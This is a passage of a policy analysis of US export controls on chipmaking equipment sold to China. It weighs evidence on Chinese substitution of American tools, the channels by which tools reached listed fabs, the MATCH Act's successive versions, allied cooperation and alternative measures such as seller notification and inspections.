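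Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that unilateral American controls have "turbocharged" the effort. Chinese fabs now see American suppliers as unreliable and are replacing them with Chinese, Japanese and European ones. Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) covers a newer report with a similar conclusion. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment companies that would gain from looser rules, paid for the work by Reinsch and colleagues. Allen's paper had funding from the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

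The two positions are closer than they first appear. Allen accepts that American controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more, but he denies that this is enough, because the controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. Reinsch and colleagues can accept that the policy predates the controls and still argue that the controls sped it up.

YMTC's history can support either side of the debate over whether the controls prompted Chinese firms to replace American technology. In 2019, three years before BIS listed it, the company assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology. Allen treats this as evidence that the drive to replace it came before the controls. But YMTC began this effort a year after the United States had cut off the telecommunications company ZTE, so it was reacting to American policy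 toward another company. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Chinese state funding also shifted, with the third national chip fund giving priority to equipment after the controls became stricter.

Allen's sales data cannot settle the argument. A fab that expects to lose access to Lam's etchers has good reason to buy as many as it can while paying a Chinese company to develop a replacement. Lam's revenue would then rise for several years before falling. The recent increase in Chinese toolmakers' domestic share, by contrast, can overstate their progress, because their share will rise when fabs stop stockpiling foreign machines, even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before.

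A comparison of two Chinese fabs that make similar chips, one on the Entity List and one not, would provide better evidence. If the listed fab replaced its American etchers much faster, the controls would be the likely cause. If both switched at the same pace, the quality of Chinese etchers and government subsidies would explain more. The comparison would also need to show whether the American company's lost orders went to Chinese suppliers or to Tokyo Electron. All five toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP sales data that might allow part of this comparison, but the committee did not publish sales by customer.

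The available data partly support both sides. China has made the least progress in lithography, where the controls are strictest, which supports Allen, although lithography is also the hardest technology to copy. The sudden gain in ion implanters fits Reinsch and colleagues better, since BIS tightened controls on some of those machines in December 2024. That gain is weak evidence, though, because the data cover only one year and one type of tool.

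Allen's paper also documents a drawback of the controls that neither side disputes. American toolmakers moved much of their China business to plants abroad, at first partly to stay legally outside the controls. In 2016, their equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China. By 2024, the ratio was 3.1.

### Have tools stayed away from military-linked companies?

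Sales of American tools to a fab mostly stop once BIS lists it. Companies already on a US list provided only about 2 percent of Lam's and KLA's combined revenue in 2024. But listed fabs still receive foreign tools, and the fabs around Huawei grew quickly before BIS listed them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools.

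The controls may have become more effective since BIS tightened SMIC's terms and nearly stopped granting new licenses, but no public figures cover sales to listed fabs after early 2025. The effect on China's military is even harder to measure because nobody has published evidence of how many chips these fabs supply for weapons. A fall in their equipment purchases would show that the controls had hurt the fabs, but not whether they had weakened the military.

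### Which gap let most of the tools through?

The four candidates are illegal sales that BIS did not detect, sales under license, lawful sales to unlisted fabs, and sales by allied toolmakers. These categories overlap. For example, ASML's sale of a scanner to SwaySure in early 2024 was both a sale by an allied toolmaker and a sale to an unlisted fab. The committee's 2024 data can instead be divided by seller and buyer.

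| Seller | Buyer already on a US list | Buyer listed later, by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American toolmakers | $0.8 billion | At least $3.3 billion (Lam alone) |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | $4.2 billion | About $4 billion to $5 billion |

Allied companies made roughly two-thirds of these sales. The share would be somewhat lower if the table included what Applied and KLA sold to fabs that were listed later. More than half of the total went to companies that were not yet on any list. Allied sales and sales made before the buyer was listed together account for most of the total, and between $4 billion and $5 billion falls into both categories.

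Licenses explain much less, at least in 2024. American sales to companies already on a list came to $0.8 billion, and some of those sales may not have needed a license. Licensing probably mattered more in 2021 and 2022, when BIS was approving most applications to supply SMIC.

Known illegal sales are tiny by comparison. Applied's completed shipments to SMIC averaged about $70 million a year. Undetected sales would have to be 60 times as large to match what ASML and Tokyo Electron sold to listed companies in 2024. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that there is no public evidence for the most dramatic accusation, that an EUV scanner reached China.

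Dollar totals understate the importance of lithography. SMIC could not make 7 nm chips without immersion scanners, and ASML supplied nearly all of China's. Dutch rules allowed most of those sales, so adding American investigators would not have stopped them.

The evidence is weakest on what happened to machines after delivery. About $25 billion of China's 2024 purchases went to fabs not in the table, and some of those machines may have moved to a listed fab or an advanced line. Patel and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment, but they give no evidence for a figure that large. Even a tenth of that amount would rival some of the other channels, and BIS would need inspectors and engineers to detect the diversion.

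The evidence does not support the claim that enforcement capacity decides whether the controls on chipmaking tools work, because the rules allowed most of the sales that mattered. The claim is stronger for finished dies and memory, where more investigators might have made a real difference. Huawei's AI chips in 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on TSMC dies that it should never have received, and smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still adding to its output in 2026.

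## Would a ban on the whole country work better than naming firms?

A country-wide control restricts sales of a machine to every buyer in China, whatever they plan to make with it. The United States and its allies already control EUV scanners and a few dozen other tools this way. Extending these controls to more machines would stop sales of them to fabs that BIS has not yet listed. If the Netherlands and Japan joined in, it would also stop many sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would press both countries to join. The case for a country-wide ban is much stronger for lithography scanners than for etching and deposition machines.

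### Stopping the machine instead of judging the customer

Supporters of a country-wide ban argue that an unlisted fab can replace a listed one, that fabs can move machines between plants, and that US officials cannot reliably check what a Chinese plant makes. They conclude that stopping a machine at the border is easier than judging who will use it. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who sponsors the Senate version of the MATCH Act, complains of "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, makes the same case.

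There is fairly good evidence that unlisted fabs can replace listed ones. SwaySure and Pengxinxu bought from all five toolmakers while Pengxinwei, which has the same owner, was on the Entity List. Calling these two "front companies" is misleading because they are real factories. A new factory needs a building, trained engineers and a long period of test production before it can take over another fab's work, so BIS has time to list it if someone is monitoring new fabs. The ease of replacing listed fabs is therefore an argument for faster listing as well as for a country-wide ban.

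Chinese firms could plausibly move machines between fabs, but there is little public evidence that they do. A relocated scanner or etcher needs to be reinstalled and recalibrated, usually with help from the toolmaker's engineers, who would probably notice the move. A stronger reason to distrust a buyer's promise about end use is that a fab may be able to misuse a machine without moving it, if the machine can make both mature and advanced chips.

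End-use checks reveal very little about what a Chinese fab makes, but a countrywide ban is easier to enforce than a list of named firms only for some machines. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, nearly all from ASML, and a government can track that many very large machines from one supplier. Etchers and deposition tools are harder to track because they are smaller and more numerous, and several companies make them, including some in China.

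A country-wide rule also shifts disputes from who the customer is to what the machine can do. Governments have to set a technical limit, and toolmakers can design or revive a model that falls just outside it, as Moolenaar accused ASML of doing with the NXT:1965i. A technical limit is still an improvement, because engineers can measure a scanner's performance, unlike a buyer's intentions.

### What officials would still have to catch

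A ban on sales to China would not stop a trading company in a third country from buying an etcher and sending it on. It could make such resales more profitable. Suppose a reseller buys a machine for $1 million and sells it to a Chinese fab for $2 million. If the maximum fine is twice the sale price, the deal is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. If a wider ban pushes the price up to $4 million, that threshold rises to 37.5 percent. BIS would then have to catch a larger share of smugglers to deter them as well as before. A small reseller abroad may also never pay the fine.

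Parts are harder to stop than machines because they fit in a crate and have many legitimate buyers. Servicing is even harder to stop because an engineer in Japan can diagnose a fault over a video call without anything passing through customs.

Under a countrywide ban, officials would still need to know who the customers are. The MATCH Act exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, so a toolmaker could ship a restricted machine to Samsung's Chinese fab if its license allowed it. Someone would have to make sure the machine stayed there.

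Applied's shipments through South Korea would have been illegal under either approach. A broader rule for foreign-made goods would have removed the company's excuse that the machines were no longer American, but BIS would still have had to discover the shipments.

Lawmakers seem to accept that wider controls need more enforcement. On the day the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, it also approved bills to post more export control officers abroad (by 41 votes to 3), to reward and protect whistleblowers (43 to 1) and to modernize BIS's computer systems (39 to 5).

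### The MATCH Act as introduced

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 2, 2026. The original bill combined country-wide controls on certain machines with a near-total cutoff of certain fabs.

The country-wide part covered chipmaking equipment that China could not produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It listed all DUV immersion scanners, whatever their accuracy, along with equipment for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and etching and filling through-silicon vias. Each item in BIS's node-agnostic category, 3B993, also belonged on the list unless officials decided otherwise.

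The second part covered any Chinese-owned plant in China that makes advanced-node chips, and every plant belonging to CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC. Toolmakers could not sell these plants anything the United States can bring under the EAR, or service the equipment they already had. It also covered Chinese toolmakers, which would have lost their foreign components.

So the bill combined a country-wide rule with lists of firms, and it defined the firms far more broadly than BIS does. It covered any plant that had ever belonged to one of the named companies, shared an owner with one, or manufactured at its direction. That would have included CXMT's sister company Changxin Jidian, which the suspended Affiliates Rule would have missed. But the definition also extended to companies with a "technology transfer or collaboration agreement" with a named firm. Read literally, it might have covered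 Samsung, which has reportedly licensed patents from YMTC, though the sponsors presumably did not intend that.

The bill gave allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own to their companies' machines, using the foreign direct product rule and counting any amount of controlled American content. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, only if they certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that the delay served national security despite the risk that China would stockpile machines.

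### How the bill changed

Later in April, Baumgartner offered a much milder replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | As introduced | April replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| License policy for sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
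| Servicing at restricted fabs | License required, with a policy of denial | License required, with no stated policy of denial |
| Chipmakers singled out | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC | CXMT, SMIC and YMTC |
| Node-agnostic tools under the country-wide rule | Presumptively all | Immersion scanners only |

The last two changes matter most to American toolmakers. Under the first version, they could have lost Hua Hong, which mainly makes older chips, as a customer, and lost sales of many ordinary etchers and deposition machines across China. The replacement removed both threats, though officials could still add tools later. The main addition to the country-wide list was immersion scanners, which no American company makes. American toolmakers would therefore lose relatively little additional business under the replacement, and Tokyo Electron would have to stop selling to fabs that American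 companies already cannot supply freely.

The replacement covers immersion scanners by borrowing BIS's definition without its accuracy limit, so the NXT:1965i would no longer escape.

The bill's treatment of servicing became less certain. Officials would have to certify each year that governments review servicing applications "under the same standard". This phrase could mean the same presumption of denial that applies to sales, or only that every country uses the same policy. If governments approved most applications, ASML could keep SMIC's existing scanners running, and the bill would lose what ChinaTalk considers its largest potential effect.

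Baumgartner offered another version in June, for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day deadline and the weaker servicing language. It required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools and fabs to restrict, and let them send certifications to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality would suit the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have preferred to act discreetly, but it would prevent outsiders from checking whether an ally had matched the American rules.

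The long deadline weakens both later versions. At the 2024 pace, Chinese companies could buy about 60 more immersion scanners in 240 days, or about 74 if officials used the full extension. They have bought fewer recently, but a public deadline would give them a reason to speed up.

ChinaTalk argues that a statute would stop any future administration from reversing the controls without Congress. This is an advantage over a BIS rule, which an administration can suspend on its own, as the Trump administration did with the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. But the House versions expire after five years, and an administration that wanted a deal with China could still approve licenses or enforce the law weakly.

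### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8 on April 22, after adopting another amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote. By mid-July, Senate leaders had included a version in their package of changes to the defense bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The article also reported significant opposition in the technology industry to the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. American Compass, a conservative group that supports all three bills, describes the Senate version of the MATCH Act as stronger than the House committee's.

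Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that this was the last approval the bills needed before they could be added to the defense package.

IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. But the negotiated defense bill released that evening included the act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news digest, the act presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen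 Huang hearing* (2026) expected Congress to pass the bill within days.

On December 9, both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill and the president still had to sign it. Its chances looked good, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Anger over Nvidia chips smuggled to China gave the measure its final push, though that smuggling has little to do with chipmaking tools. A year earlier, the White House had backed an effort to remove a similar measure on AI chips from that year's defense bill.

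If the MATCH Act failed, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, and they probably would, perhaps in a narrower form. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors in the House, and Gallego expects support for restricting China's access to chip technology to continue. If the act passes with the June timetable and the president signs it in late December, the new Congress will oversee its main deadlines. BIS and the State Department will have until late March to identify the tools and fabs, and the allies will have until late August.

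### Would the allies cooperate?

The Dutch government says it alone should decide what Dutch companies export, and it repeated in November that it would not take orders from Washington. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, and Jetten, the prime minister, had promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped. IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma would fly to Washington for two days of talks on December 9. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

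According to ChinaTalk, the United States last tried something similar on a large scale in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the order within months.

The comparison is not exact. Washington issued the pipeline order with little consultation, but it has been negotiating over chipmaking tools for years. European leaders considered the gas essential, whereas ASML's sales to China are mainly a commercial interest. The United States also has more leverage now because ASML's machines contain American parts.

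However, leverage over ASML would not necessarily bring the Dutch government's cooperation. If the Netherlands matched the controls, Dutch licensing officials and customs officers would help enforce them. If the United States imposed them, BIS would have to police ASML's shipments and repairs in China largely by itself. The June version would have BIS send letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining the new rules and penalties, but BIS would still need evidence to punish anyone who broke the rules. The threat of US controls therefore works best if it persuades the Netherlands to adopt matching controls, so that BIS doesn't have to impose its own.

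### Lost sales and research

China provided about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+, and its share is higher at Lam. Toolmakers use revenue from today's machines to develop the next generation, so losing enough Chinese sales could slow the companies that the controls are meant to keep ahead.

Under the milder version, toolmakers would lose much less than their total sales to China, because ASML could still sell dry scanners to most Chinese fabs and Lam could still sell many etchers. A company that spends 15 percent of its revenue on research and lost a tenth of its sales could keep its research budget intact by spending about 17 percent of its remaining revenue, though its shareholders would earn less. Toolmakers may also recover some of the lost sales if chipmakers outside China expand.

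Over a longer period, the risk to research is greater. If Chinese toolmakers won most of their home market, they would have the revenue to improve their machines and could start to compete abroad. A ban on machines that Chinese companies can already make would give them that market almost immediately.

### Chinese retaliation

In July, Beijing called the three export control measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could retaliate by restricting rare earths or punishing foreign companies that obey the American rules. The timing is awkward because the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on January 10, 2027, and China's matching concession expires at about the same time.

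ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might react less harshly to a law passed by Congress than to a presidential decision. It cites a 1974 law that denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms and, in its view, did little damage to relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a different law on China was useful in negotiations because he could refer Chinese complaints to Congress.

This argument is optimistic because the president would still have to sign the defense bill, and Chinese officials know the administration could grant licenses or seek an extension for an ally. They may retaliate to get those concessions.

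### Substitution and older chips

A country-wide ban gives every Chinese fab a reason to buy Chinese tools, including fabs that had expected to keep their foreign suppliers. Evidence is mixed on how much earlier controls sped up this shift. The MATCH Act's sponsors have tried to limit the effect by focusing on machines that China cannot yet make well and by cutting off components to Chinese toolmakers.

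A countrywide ban makes sense for lithography, at least for a few years. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years. But Chinese fabs already own hundreds of immersion scanners and would keep using them. A ban on new scanners would limit expansion first and would reduce existing production only if parts and servicing also stopped.

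A country-wide ban would affect the supply of older chips for cars, appliances and other products. Fabs use immersion scanners to make 28 nm chips, so banning sales of the scanners would eventually limit how much 28 nm capacity China can add. Manufacturers elsewhere could build more capacity, although probably at higher cost. Suddenly ending servicing would be much more disruptive because it could shut down lines that car companies already depend on.

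The weaker servicing language may be useful here. Under the April text, companies would need a license to service restricted machines at most Chinese-owned fabs, including those that make only older chips. Without a blanket policy of denial, governments could approve repairs at a 28 nm plant that supplies carmakers and refuse them at SMIC's 7 nm lines, though they would then be judging customers again.

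### Controlling every tool for 300 mm wafers

The House Select Committee on the CCP has proposed a simpler and much broader rule that would control all tools for 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use this size, so the rule would cover nearly all the equipment they need. Officials would not have to measure how fast an etcher switches gases, or guess what a fab intends to make. BIS already uses wafer size in its license policy for SMIC's parent company.

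The rule is simple, but fabs also use 300 mm wafers for many of the older chips in ordinary products. Applied across China, it would probably cover most of what the five toolmakers sell there. Objections about lost revenue, retaliation and shortages of older chips would be far more serious than under the MATCH Act.

A ban based on wafer size would cover many types of etching, cleaning and deposition machines that Chinese companies already sell. Chinese fabs could replace some of the banned machines fairly quickly, so the ban would reduce the restricted toolmakers' sales without hurting advanced production much. The wafer-size test would be more useful as a reporting threshold than as a ban.

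### Notification, tracking and inspections by sellers

BIS could require toolmakers to notify it before they ship a node-agnostic machine to any Chinese fab, as suppliers to Wuhan Xinxin already must. Notification would not stop a sale by itself. But if a little-known company in Shenzhen ordered machines from all three American toolmakers within a few months, BIS would know before most of the machines arrived and could investigate or send is-informed letters. This would have helped with SwaySure and Pengxinxu if BIS had enough analysts to read the notices and was willing to act on them.

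Location tracking would address the risk of a fab moving a machine. Congress is considering something similar for AI chips in the Chip Security Act, another of the bills in the defense package. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including electronic location checks and periodic audits. Chipmaking machines are easier to track than chips because they are large, rarely move and need regular support. A toolmaker could also tie its software keys to a site, so that a relocated machine would stop working until an engineer reset it.

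The toolmaker's engineers might notice when a fab switches to more advanced chips without moving the machine, which a tracker cannot detect. BIS could make regular inspections by the seller a condition of supplying parts and service. A fab that refused would gradually lose the use of its machines, and the seller would not need the Chinese government to arrange an official visit.

Sellers would be reluctant to report their own customers. Fabs could hide evidence if they knew when inspectors were coming, a problem Rehman raises about audits under the chip bill. Inspections would therefore have to be unannounced, and BIS would need to compare the sellers' reports with other information, such as which parts a fab orders. Chinese law might also forbid a fab from cooperating. If only American companies had to inspect, fabs could avoid the visits by buying from Tokyo Electron, so even this narrower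 option would work much better with allied support.
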